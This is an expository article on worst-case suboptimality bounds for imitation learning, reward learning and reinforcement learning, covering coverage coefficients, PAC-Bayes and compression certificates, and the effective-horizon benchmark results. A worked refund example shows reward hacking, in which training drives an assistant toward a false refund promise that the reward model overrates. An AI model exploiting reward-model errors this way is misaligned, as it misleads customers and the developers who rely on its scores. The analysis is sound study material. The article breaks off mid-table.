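# What worst-case suboptimality bounds in alignment theory have told practitioners

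## What a suboptimality bound says

In machine learning theory, a suboptimality bound is a proven limit on how much worse a trained system can be than a standard such as the best possible system or a human expert whose behavior it copies. Researchers prove such bounds for imitation learning, in which a system learns from demonstrations; reward learning, in which a second model learns from human judgments to score the system's behavior; and safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error within set limits. Each bound is an inequality in which the shortfall is at most a quantity that depends on the data, the task and the theorem's assumptions.

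### A policy and its shortfall

A customer-service assistant might handle a billing complaint in five steps: it reads the complaint, asks for an account number, looks up the charge, decides whether the rules allow a refund, and writes the reply. The assistant's policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps what it observes at each step to a distribution over actions. The horizon, H, is the number of steps, so H = 5. If a good step earns a reward of 1 and a botched one earns 0, the policy's return, which is its average total reward per complaint, can be at most 5. If an experienced human agent (the expert) has a return of 4.6 and the assistant has a return of 4.1, the assistant's suboptimality relative to the expert, or regret, is 0.5.

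The comparison policy need not be a good one. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allow the expert to be any policy. An assistant with zero regret relative to a careless agent performs only as well as that agent.

The horizon H also depends on how a theorem divides the task into steps. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a policy that takes one step per token (a word or piece of a word), so a 500-token reply has H = 500. Most theory of reward learning treats the whole reply as one action, so H = 1.

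Nobody can write down the true reward for a reply to an angry customer, so developers ask people to compare replies and fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model gives each reply a score that stands in for the true reward. Training against those scores starts from a base policy, typically a language model already trained on demonstrations. In the standard setup, the base policy also generated the replies that people compared.

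### The parts of a bound

Many bounds fit one template:

$$\text{suboptimality} \;\le\; (\text{problem constant}) \times (\text{statistical error}) \;+\; (\text{misspecification})$$

Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a network to predict the expert's next action. Foster and colleagues lay out the classical bound for it in two steps. Let n be the number of demonstrations, Π the set of candidate policies, |Π| its size and R the largest possible return. First, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone departs from the expert on a fraction of steps no larger than about log(|Π|/δ)/n, as measured in situations that the expert reaches. Second, one departure can derail the rest of the episode and cost as much as R, and an episode offers H chances to depart. Multiplying gives

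$$\text{suboptimality} \;\lesssim\; R\,H \cdot \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The fraction is the statistical error, which shrinks as data accumulates, and RH is the problem constant. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 16.8 and the statistical error is 0.0017. For the five-step assistant, RH is 25, so the bound is 0.042 out of a possible 5. For a task with 500 steps, each worth up to 1, RH is 250,000 and the bound is 420 out of a possible 500. With half as many demonstrations, the bound is 841. Theorists call a bound vacuous when it exceeds the largest possible loss, because it then rules nothing out.

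This calculation omits the last part of the template because the classical bound assumes realizability, meaning that some candidate in Π matches the expert exactly. Misspecification is the failure of that assumption. For example, if the human agent can see an account history that the network cannot, some error remains however many demonstrations the developers collect. Rohatgi and colleagues' general guarantee multiplies the error of the best candidate by an approximation factor and adds a statistical term that vanishes as data grows. They prove that for ordinary next-token training, the factor can grow with the horizon.

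The phrase "with probability 1 − δ" refers to randomness in sampling the data. A sample of 10,000 complaints might by chance contain almost no disputed charges. With δ = 0.05, at most one training set in twenty leads to a policy that breaks the bound. The 95 percent describes training sets, not the share of customers who get good service. Suboptimality is an average over episodes, so an average loss of 0.042 is compatible with losing all 5 points on one complaint in 120. The probability δ does not cover the chance that an assumption is false. Because δ is inside a logarithm, going from one failure in twenty to one in two thousand raises the bound by only 27 percent.

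Theorems differ in which random draws the probability covers. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026), it covers the prompts and sampled replies in an evaluation. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy against a reward model shaped by people's judgments.) The theorem takes the reward model as given, with whatever error it has.

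The symbols O and ≲ both mean "at most, up to a constant factor", and that factor can be large. If it is 10, the assistant's 0.042 becomes 0.42. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, say that their ≲ also drops problem parameters they consider less important at that point, such as the range of the losses. The omitted factors can matter more than the ones shown. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a bound for learning from pairwise preferences in which the error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Their bound includes a factor that a summary might skip, e raised to twice the range of the reward. This factor is 7.4 for a range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 5. A developer would need nearly nine million times as many comparisons to offset that difference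 with data alone.

### What the worst case ranges over

Foster and Rakhlin define the difficulty of a learning task as its minimax value, a single figure for a whole class of problems. An algorithm's worst-case result is its result on the problem in the class where it does worst. The minimax value is the best worst-case result that any algorithm achieves.

The class contains every problem that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. For the billing assistant, this includes every way customers might respond, every expert in Π and every reward with a return of at most 5, even in combinations that no company will ever meet. The class excludes any change that breaks the assumptions, such as a new product line that brings complaints unlike those in the demonstrations. For each problem, the theorem bounds only the average over episodes, not the result for the worst single customer. Some exclusion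 is unavoidable because, without any restriction, the number of examples a learner needs grows with the number of possible inputs. This result is called the no-free-lunch theorem.

An upper bound is a quantity that suboptimality never exceeds. To prove one, it is enough to show that some algorithm stays within it on every problem in the class. A lower bound means that suboptimality must be at least a given size on some problem. A strong lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those not yet invented. Many published lower bounds are weaker and apply to only one algorithm, so a different algorithm might do better.

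### How a small average error becomes a large one

Most bounds in reward learning rest on one short inequality. Write p(y) for the probability that the base policy gives response y, q(y) for the probability under a new policy, and e(y) for the reward model's error on y, its score minus the true reward. Then

$$\sum_y q(y)\,e(y) \;=\; \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,e(y) \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_y p(y)\,e(y)^2}.$$

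The equality comes from multiplying and dividing by p. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root-mean-squares. The sum under the first root is the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 when the policies agree and grows as the new policy favors responses that the base policy rarely gives, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. It also equals 1 plus the χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the new policy gives a response that the base policy never gives, the coefficient is infinite and the inequality is useless. Tang and colleagues call the coefficient's square root an amplification factor because it multiplies the reward model's error on its training data.

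Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, and the assistant has three possible replies. Reply A declines and explains the rule (true reward 0.7). Reply B apologizes vaguely (0.5). Reply C promises money that the company will not pay (0.1). The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C 0.9, because the people who compared replies rarely saw it. The base policy produces C with probability 0.01, so the mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.0064, and its square root is 0.08.

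| | Base policy | Slight shift to C | Strong shift to C | Strong shift to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Probability of B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Probability of C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Coverage coefficient | 1 | 1.82 | 81.0 | 9.05 |
| Limit on average error | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.720 | 0.241 |
| Actual average error | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.720 | 0.016 |
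| Average reward-model score | 0.684 | 0.702 | 0.876 | 0.524 |
| Average true reward | 0.676 | 0.622 | 0.156 | 0.508 |

The reward model looks very accurate on the base policy's own replies, with an average error under 0.01. The strong shift makes C ninety times as likely, and the average error becomes ninety times as large. The score rises from 0.684 to 0.876 while the true reward falls sharply, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

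In that column the limit and the actual error agree to three decimals. In the last column the limit is fifteen times too high, because the inequality contains only the average squared error and has to hold wherever the error lies. Training against this reward model leads to C, because the model overrates that reply, and so it produces the worst case that the inequality allows. It would never lead to the last column, where the score is lower than at the start.

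A bound on reward-model error can be turned into a bound on suboptimality by comparing the trained policy with another policy, such as one that always gives reply A. If the trained policy scores at least as well on the reward model, it can fall short in true reward only if the model underrates the comparison policy, overrates the trained one, or both. The inequality limits the first error to 0.084 and the second to 0.720, so the shortfall is at most 0.804. The actual shortfall is 0.544. Huang and colleagues build their preference-learning guarantee on the same split. Its weakness is that the second limit depends on the trained policy's coverage, which nobody knows before training. Without some way to control that term, a guarantee has to allow for the worst-covered policy that training might produce.

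Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, in general, a cleverer algorithm could not do much better with the same reward model. Their result holds for any base policy and any coverage level from 16 up to the highest that the base policy permits. For every algorithm, there is a true reward, a reward model with the stated squared error and a comparison policy within that coverage level such that the algorithm falls short of the comparison policy by at least a quarter of √(coverage × squared error), however much computation it uses. At a coverage of 81 and a squared error of 0.0064, the shortfall is at least 0.18.

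That 0.18 is a minimax figure, the same for every problem with the given coverage and error. An instance-dependent bound uses quantities specific to the problem. For example, the policy of always giving reply A has a coverage coefficient of 1.11, which limits the reward model's error to 0.084, while the policy of always giving reply C has a coefficient of 100 and a limit of 0.8. The instance-dependent bound is far more informative when someone can supply its inputs.

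A change in prompts affects the limit on the error in the same way as a change in policy. Tang and colleagues split the amplification factor into a part for prompts and a part for responses. If half of the prompts in the comparison data concerned billing and every customer now asks about billing, the prompt part is √2, which raises the limit on the error by 41 percent even though the policy has not changed.

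### Three services a bound can do

A practitioner can use a bound to get a number to rely on, to rank two designs, or to show that a goal is impossible without a further assumption. These uses place very different requirements on a theorem.

A bound gives a number that practitioners can rely on only if its constants are explicit and its inputs can be measured. One part of the theorem by Tang and colleagues meets both conditions. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring any penalty for distance from the base policy, it limits how far the average reward-model score in an evaluation can stray from its long-run value. With 10,000 prompts, four replies to each and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.022, provided that the developers settled on the policy before they drew the prompts. Developers usually can't compute another part, the amplification factor times the reward model's root-mean-square error,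 because preference labels do not reveal the true reward. They can therefore use the theorem to calculate how precisely an evaluation measures the reward-model score, but usually not how far that score is from the true reward.

Bounds with unknown constants can still help rank designs. If one design's error grows with H and the other's with H², the constants may not matter on long tasks. But the difference between two upper bounds depends on the proofs as well as the designs. Theorists long favored methods that query the expert during training over plain behavior cloning, because their error bounds grew more slowly with the horizon. Foster and colleagues then analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which practitioners already used, and removed a factor of H from the bound for cases where the expert is deterministic and one network is used at every step. In that setting, much of the supposed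 advantage of querying the expert had come from the analysis. A ranking is more reliable when it compares an upper bound for one design with a lower bound for the other.

*Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Sham Kakade, gives a simple case in which efficient learning is impossible. An agent chooses between two actions at every step, and exactly one complete sequence of choices earns a reward. With 30 steps there are more than a billion sequences, and an agent with no other information can only try them. One natural assumption is that the value of each action, when the best actions follow it, is a weighted sum of d known features. The notes present a theorem that, even under this assumption, the number of trials needed in some problems grows exponentially in d or the number of steps H, whichever is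 smaller. A developer in that position would do better to look for another source of information than to keep tuning the exploration method, and in the 30-step example one successful demonstration would be enough.

What a developer should change depends on how much the impossibility result covers. Rohatgi and colleagues distinguish limits on a particular kind of training objective, limits on every algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, and limits on every algorithm regardless of running time. A developer may be able to get around the first kind with a different objective and the second with more computation, but the third requires different data or a stronger assumption.

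## Checking a bound against neural networks

To check a bound against trained networks, researchers list its assumptions, find a measurable stand-in for each, put the measured values into the formula, and see whether the result predicts how the networks perform. Many bounds turn out to be vacuous, and some that are not vacuous still predict very little about performance.

### Assumptions and their stand-ins

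| Assumption | What a theorem requires | What a developer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Some candidate matches the expert or the true reward exactly | Whether larger networks still reach lower error on fresh data |
| Class size | A finite or otherwise limited set of candidates | The bits needed to store the trained network, or the change that training made to it |
| Coverage | The base policy or the data gives enough probability to good behavior | The ratio of two policies' probabilities on sampled responses |
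| Exact optimization | Training returns the best-scoring candidate | The spread of final scores across random seeds and optimizers |
| Bounded reward | The return never exceeds a known limit | The range of scores, or the limit that developers impose by clipping them |
| Exploration | The agent tries actions according to a stated rule | The rule in the training code |

Bounded reward is the easiest of these to guarantee. A program that marks answers right or wrong gives a reward of 0 or 1, and a developer can clip a reward model's scores. The other stand-ins can be misleading. If ten training runs end with the same score, they may all have missed the same better policy. Coverage estimates can miss rare responses. In the refund example, the base policy gives the false promise with probability 0.01, so a sample of 50 replies has about a 60 percent chance of containing none.

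### The size of the class

The classical bound for behavior cloning limits the fraction of steps where the clone departs from the expert to about log(|Π|/δ)/n. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits, so |Π| is 2 to that power and log|Π| is about 7.8 × 10¹⁰. With 100,000 demonstrations, the bound is about 780,000. A fraction cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous even before multiplying by the problem constant. Lowering it to 0.01 would take 7.8 trillion demonstrations. Rounding every parameter to 4 bits would lower the bound only by a factor of four.

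The log|Π| term is large because the theorem has to hold whichever candidate training picks, and any of them might match the demonstrations by luck. The simplest proof gives every candidate an equal share, δ/|Π|, of the permitted chance of failure. A researcher can instead assign each candidate h a probability P(h) before seeing the data and give it the share δP(h), which replaces log|Π| with log(1/P(h)). A common choice makes P(h) roughly 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the number of bits that a compression scheme, also fixed beforehand, needs to store h. The term is then about 0.69b, and the number of parameters affects it only by changing b.

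PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalize this idea to a policy that draws a network at random from some distribution each time it acts. The term is then the KL divergence between that distribution and the one fixed in advance. Suppose the fixed distribution gives every network equal probability, one network in a million does the job well, and the policy draws uniformly from the networks that do. The KL divergence is then log(10⁶), or about 13.8, however many networks there are in total.

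### What the newest non-vacuous bounds certify

Compression suits fine-tuning, because the base model comes first and only the change to it needs storing. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied it to training in which an automatic checker marks each answer. Their theorem covers n training prompts, g sampled answers to each and an update of b bits. For rewards of 0 or 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

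$$\text{accuracy on new prompts} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy on training prompts} \;-\; \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{g}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{0.69\,b + 2\log b + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Sampling adds a difficulty that ordinary classifiers do not have, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Zhu and colleagues rewrote each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and random numbers drawn in advance. The random numbers do not depend on the model, so the standard proof works for prompts and random numbers together.

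The formula gives a useful guarantee only when the update is very small. If training changed all 4 billion parameters of their base model, at 16 bits each, the formula would subtract more than 200 from an accuracy that cannot exceed 1, even with 456,285 math problems. Zhu and colleagues therefore first trained a teacher with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. They then trained a student with far fewer trainable weights to imitate the teacher, and rounded each of those weights to one of five levels. The student's update was on average 14,796 times as compressible as the teacher's, and the student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy. For prompt sampling in math, they report a penalty of 7 to 8 points, which the formula would give for an update of about 7,400 bits, less than a kilobyte.

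With δ = 0.05, the certified accuracies in math, programming, general knowledge and database queries are 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Because no policy can score above 1, a certified accuracy also limits suboptimality. For example, a student with a certified accuracy of 0.70 is at most 0.30 below the best possible policy.

The certificate covers the student's average accuracy on prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. It does not cover the more accurate teacher. It also requires a base model that does not depend on the training prompts, and this requirement would not be met if the base model's developers had already trained it on some of them.

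A test set gives a tighter guarantee for less work. With 4,096 labeled prompts that nobody used in training or model selection, the standard calculation puts true accuracy no more than 1.9 percentage points below measured accuracy, at the same 95 percent confidence. The calculation also applies to the teacher. A compression bound has the advantage of needing no held-out data. It also rules out memorization as an explanation of the student's training score, because an update of less than a kilobyte cannot hold the answers to 456,285 problems. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) extends bounds of this kind to models that grade other models' answers, and compares them with bounds from validation data.

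For ordinary language-model training, the bounds apply to the average loss in predicting the next token. A bound can be non-vacuous, meaning better than uniform guessing, and still be very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Guessing uniformly from its vocabulary would give a loss of 15.62 bits, and the model's measured loss is 7.37. The bound therefore guarantees that the model assigns the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1.7 times the probability that uniform guessing would, while the measured loss corresponds to about 300 times. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and is vacuous.

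Larger models can have tighter bounds, although a developer counting parameters would expect the opposite. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), the bound depends on the number of parameters per training token, the variance of the loss across tokens, and the performance lost by storing the weights at low precision. When developers scale data and parameters together, the first stays roughly constant and the other two fall. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses a compression method based on self-generated training data and reports bounds that improve with model size, as the true test loss does. Compressed size per parameter fell as a power law, and if that trend continued, the certified gap between training and test loss would approach zero as models grew.

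Developers can also shrink the class by tuning a prompt instead of the weights. The class of 50-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a log size of only 541. But with 100 examples, the square-root formula gives a penalty of about 1.6, which makes the bound on accuracy vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses this case by assigning higher probability to more plausible prompts in advance.

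### Why a bound can grow while the error falls

All these certificates cover networks that researchers compressed or otherwise restricted. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives a reason why the unmodified network is harder to certify. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training error and test error for every network in a class at once. The simplest version depends on log|Π|, and more refined versions use the size of the weights instead of the number of networks.

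Nagarajan and Kolter trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits from MNIST, updating the weights after every example. As the training set grew, the test error fell like n⁻⁰·⁴³, while two published bounds grew at least as fast as n⁰·⁶⁸. With ten times as much data, the error falls by 63 percent and the bounds become almost five times as large. The bounds multiply the norms of the layers by the distance the weights have moved from their starting values, and both quantities grow with the training set. The bounds followed the trend in test error better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

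They also examine theoretically whether a better choice of class could fix this. In their simplest case, each input has a few coordinates that reveal its label and many that hold random noise. Training a linear classifier adds up the examples, so its weights contain the signal plus the accumulated noise of the training set. The noise in a new input is almost unrelated to that accumulated noise, so the signal determines the prediction and the classifier is nearly always right.

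If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and change nothing else, the noise in the weights pushes each example toward the wrong label, strongly enough that the classifier gets all of them wrong. Noise and reversed noise are equally probable, so the altered dataset was as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound must cover nearly all likely datasets paired with nearly all the classifiers that training might produce, so it must cover some classifier paired with its own altered dataset. The bound must therefore be close to 1 even though the true test error is close to 0. This is true even when the class contains only classifiers that training produces and all of them have a tiny test error.

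Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a wide two-layer network trained to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different sizes. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the altered points, while its error on ordinary test points kept falling as the training set grew.

The argument also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds in these settings, but it does not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. It is also consistent with the compression results. In the linear case, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with few parameters and a small bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier, just as a certificate for a compressed student does not apply to its teacher.

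### Testing bounds on 155 environments

In reinforcement learning, a bound can also fail because it assumes exploration that practitioners do not use. Much of the theory concerns agents that give a bonus to rarely tried actions. Common deep reinforcement learning methods mostly explore by trying actions at random, which in the worst case takes a number of attempts exponential in the horizon. Some of these methods still work very well, so the worst case predicts their performance poorly.

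Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built a dataset called BRIDGE to find out which bounds are better guides. It has 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from the Procgen video-game benchmark, and 33 on MiniGrid puzzles. The environments have 3 to 18 actions and horizons of 10 to 200 steps, with some horizons shortened to keep the number of states manageable. For each environment, a program listed every reachable state and recorded the reward and next state for every action. Laidlaw and colleagues used these tables to calculate quantities that researchers normally know only for toy problems.

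The bounds in this study permit no shortfall. They put an upper limit on the number of steps of experience an algorithm needs for an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Laidlaw and colleagues ran two standard algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and DQN (deep Q-network), for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

The best predictor they found is based on the random policy, which chooses every action with equal probability. An action's value under this policy is the average return from taking it once and then acting randomly. Always taking the highest-valued action was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO succeeded in 80 of those 104 and in only 15 of the other 51. Predicting PPO's result from this property alone would be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always predicting success.

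*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) gives an example in which the property fails. A mountain runner chooses between a forest path, which earns 0.75 on average whatever happens next, and a ridge, where the correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns 0. The ridge is worth only 0.5 to a runner who turns at random, so the forest has the higher value under the random policy. But a runner who will choose the correct turn should take the ridge. This runner earns 0.25 less by following the random policy's values, and looking one choice further ahead fixes the mistake.

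### GORP and the effective horizon

GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) is a simple algorithm that uses random behavior in this way, with as much lookahead as the task needs. It has two settings, the lookahead k and the number of trials m, and it builds a plan one action at a time:

1. From the point that the current plan reaches, list every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes that follow the plan, then the sequence, then random actions until the end.
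3. Average the returns, find the best sequence, and add its first action to the plan.
4. Repeat until the plan covers the whole episode.

With k = 1, GORP sends the mountain runner through the forest. With k = 2, it compares all four pairs of choices and finds the ridge. With A actions and H steps, there are H rounds, each with Aᵏm episodes of H steps, for a total of H²Aᵏm steps of experience. The effective horizon combines both settings in one exponent:

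$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right),$$

where m_k is the smallest number of trials that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy with lookahead k. The total is then H² × A raised to the power H_eff. The worst-case bound has the full horizon H in the exponent.

The task from Chaudhry and Ren's notes, with 30 choices between two actions and one rewarded sequence, shows how much the effective horizon depends on the reward. The random policy almost never finds the reward, so m has to be very large and the effective horizon is about 30. If the agent instead earns a point for each correct choice until its first mistake, one trial of each action is enough to show which is correct at every step, so the effective horizon is 1. GORP then needs 1,800 steps of experience, compared with a worst case of about 16 billion. The result is the same if the agent receives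 all its points at the end of the episode, because the random trials run to the end anyway.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with a worst-case bound of about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

They then compared five bounds on four metrics. The first is the rank correlation between the bound and the amount of experience the algorithm actually needed, across the environments it solved. The second is the factor by which the bound was typically wrong. The last two measure how well the bound separates solved environments from unsolved ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen solved environment has a lower bound than a randomly chosen unsolved one, and accuracy is the share of environments classified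 correctly with the best cutoff. Each cell gives the figure for PPO and then for DQN.

| Predictor | Rank correlation | Median factor of error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ / 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.76 |
| Covering length (random episodes needed to try every action in every state) | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6.3 × 10⁶ / 3.9 × 10⁶ | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.85 |
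| Planning window (lookahead that ignores later rewards) | 0.69 / 0.58 | 1.1 × 10⁵ / 8.0 × 10⁴ | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Exploration bonuses (states × actions × horizon) | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.77 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Measured result of the other algorithm (DQN or PPO) | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.99 |
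| Measured result of GORP | 0.79 / 0.65 | 7.3 / 11 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.94 |

Always predicting success would have an accuracy of 0.61 for PPO and 0.75 for DQN, and the worst-case bound hardly improves on that. The bound for exploration bonuses comes closest to the measured numbers but ranks the environments poorly. A developer who judged bounds only by whether they were vacuous would have picked it over the effective horizon. The planning window is wrong by a factor of about 100,000, yet it ranks environments fairly well and predicts whether DQN will succeed nearly as accurately as the effective horizon does.

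These results are somewhat circular, because Laidlaw and colleagues developed the effective horizon after noticing the random-policy property in the same 155 environments. As a harder test, they made 77 versions of the MiniGrid puzzles with added intermediate rewards and compared the change in required experience predicted by the effective horizon with the measured change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window did worse for PPO, at 0.20, and much better for DQN, at 0.70. The other three bounds do not depend on rewards, so they predicted no change.

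The largest practical obstacle is that calculating the effective horizon requires the full table of the environment, and anyone who has that table can compute an optimal policy directly. A developer without the table could run GORP itself, as Laidlaw and colleagues did on seven full-length Atari games. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of those algorithms in three more. The study also covers only deterministic tasks with a finite list of actions, and the effective horizon ignores generalization, an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

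### Later tests of the effective horizon

In a random environment, an agent may never see the same state twice, so GORP cannot average repeated trials from one state. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced the averages with a neural network that predicts returns from states and actions, and called the new algorithm SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). They tested it in BRIDGE environments modified to have a 25 percent chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action.

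PPO solved 96 of the 155 altered environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85 percent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. The amount of experience SQIRL needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount PPO needed, higher than the 0.48 between PPO and DQN. The researchers helped SQIRL by searching for good values of k and m separately in each environment.

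The theory behind SQIRL handles neural networks by assuming that they predict returns accurately on data like their training data. Experience makes this assumption reasonable, but it does not solve the class-size problem, because the general version of the bound includes a measure of the variety of functions the network can represent. For large networks, that measure is typically at least as large as the number of weights. The theorem can explain why random exploration works when prediction works, but it does not give a usable number for either.

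Karwowski and Douglas tested a related idea on 140 small random environments. They measured how much a policy's choices depend on the false expectation that its later actions will be random, as in the mountain race. This measure had a correlation of only 0.244 with an estimate of the effective horizon, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that the random-policy property always holds for one kind of language-model task. In these tasks, each token leads to a new state that no other path reaches, and the only reward is a fixed amount for a correct final answer. An action then has a positive random-policy value exactly when some continuation leads to a correct answer, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest value never enters a dead end if it can avoid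 one. This argument doesn't apply to the mountain race, because its successes have different values.

The theorem assumes exact values, which can be infeasible to estimate. If only one 500-token answer is correct, choosing tokens at random has almost no chance of finding it, and the effective horizon is about 500. The practical algorithm of He and colleagues relies on a pretrained model to represent the values. On three sets of competition math problems, its success rate was 8.2 percentage points higher than that of existing methods on the first attempt, and 16.8 points higher within 256 attempts. These gains show that a simpler training method can work, but not how much the theorem contributed compared with the pretrained model.

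### Measures that predict test error

Researchers studying ordinary supervised learning had already run similar comparisons on a larger scale. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks under varied common training settings and compared over 40 measures drawn from theoretical bounds and empirical work. Some measures were promising, and others failed badly.

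*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues against judging generalization measures by their average performance. A practitioner who doubles a network's width wants to know whether doing so will raise or lower the test error. Each measure in the study predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change. Most measures handled changes in training set size well, but none was reliable for changes in width and depth.

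The same objection applies to BRIDGE. A correlation of 0.81 across 155 very different environments does not mean the effective horizon will predict what happens when a developer changes one of them, and the correlations were much lower in the reward experiment.

Small changes in training can also change a measure greatly. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, a measure of the total weight along all routes through the network. With one common optimizer, the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another optimizer at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raised it to 100,000 or more again. The test error barely changed. A PAC-Bayes measure was much steadier, but it gave nearly the same values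 for three datasets of very different difficulty.

Zhang and Louis had more success with a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. The bound was close to the true error and ranked the datasets correctly. It ignores the optimizer and most training settings by construction, so it cannot help a developer choose among them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses a measure computed during training and reports correlations above 0.9 between that measure and the gap between training and test error on two image datasets. Its bound applies only to a fixed, finite test set.

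Practitioners often made forecasts without using bounds. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that existing theory could not explain how measured error fell as datasets grew, and it based its forecasts on curves fitted to the measurements. A developer can do the same with a few small training runs, though no theorem guarantees that larger runs will follow the curve.

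## Choosing between demonstrations and expert corrections

A developer who trains a policy by imitation can use an expert's time in two ways. The expert can record more demonstrations for behavior cloning, or the developer can run the partly trained policy and have the expert label the situations it reaches with the action it should have taken. Corrections are harder to organize, because someone has to operate an imperfect policy and the expert has to stay available between rounds of training. The classical theoretical argument for corrections is that their suboptimality bound can grow linearly with the horizon, while the bound for cloning grows with the square of the horizon.

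### How small errors add up to a lost episode

Suppose a delivery robot learns from a human driver to follow a sidewalk. An episode has H = 100 steps, and the robot earns 1 point for each step on the sidewalk, so the driver's return is 100. Let ε be the clone's error rate, meaning the probability, averaged over steps, that it chooses a different action from the driver's in the situations that the driver reaches. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the clone's return is at most εH² below the driver's. The argument has three steps:

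1. Until the clone first departs from what the driver would do, it meets the same situations as the driver, so ε describes it correctly.
2. The expected number of departures in one of the driver's episodes is εH, so the probability of at least one departure is at most εH.
3. After a departure, the clone may be somewhere the driver never went, and ε gives no information about what it does there. At worst it earns nothing more, which costs up to H points.

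Multiplying εH by H gives a bound of εH². With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound is 100, which is the whole return, even though the clone agrees with the driver 99 percent of the time.

The actual loss depends on how the departures are spread over episodes, which the error rate ε does not measure. All three clones below have ε = 0.01.

| When the clone departs from the driver | Share of episodes with a departure | Loss if nothing is earned afterward |
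|---|---|---|
| At every step of one episode in 100, never in the others | 0.01 | 1 |
| At random, with probability 0.01 at each step | 0.63 | 37 |
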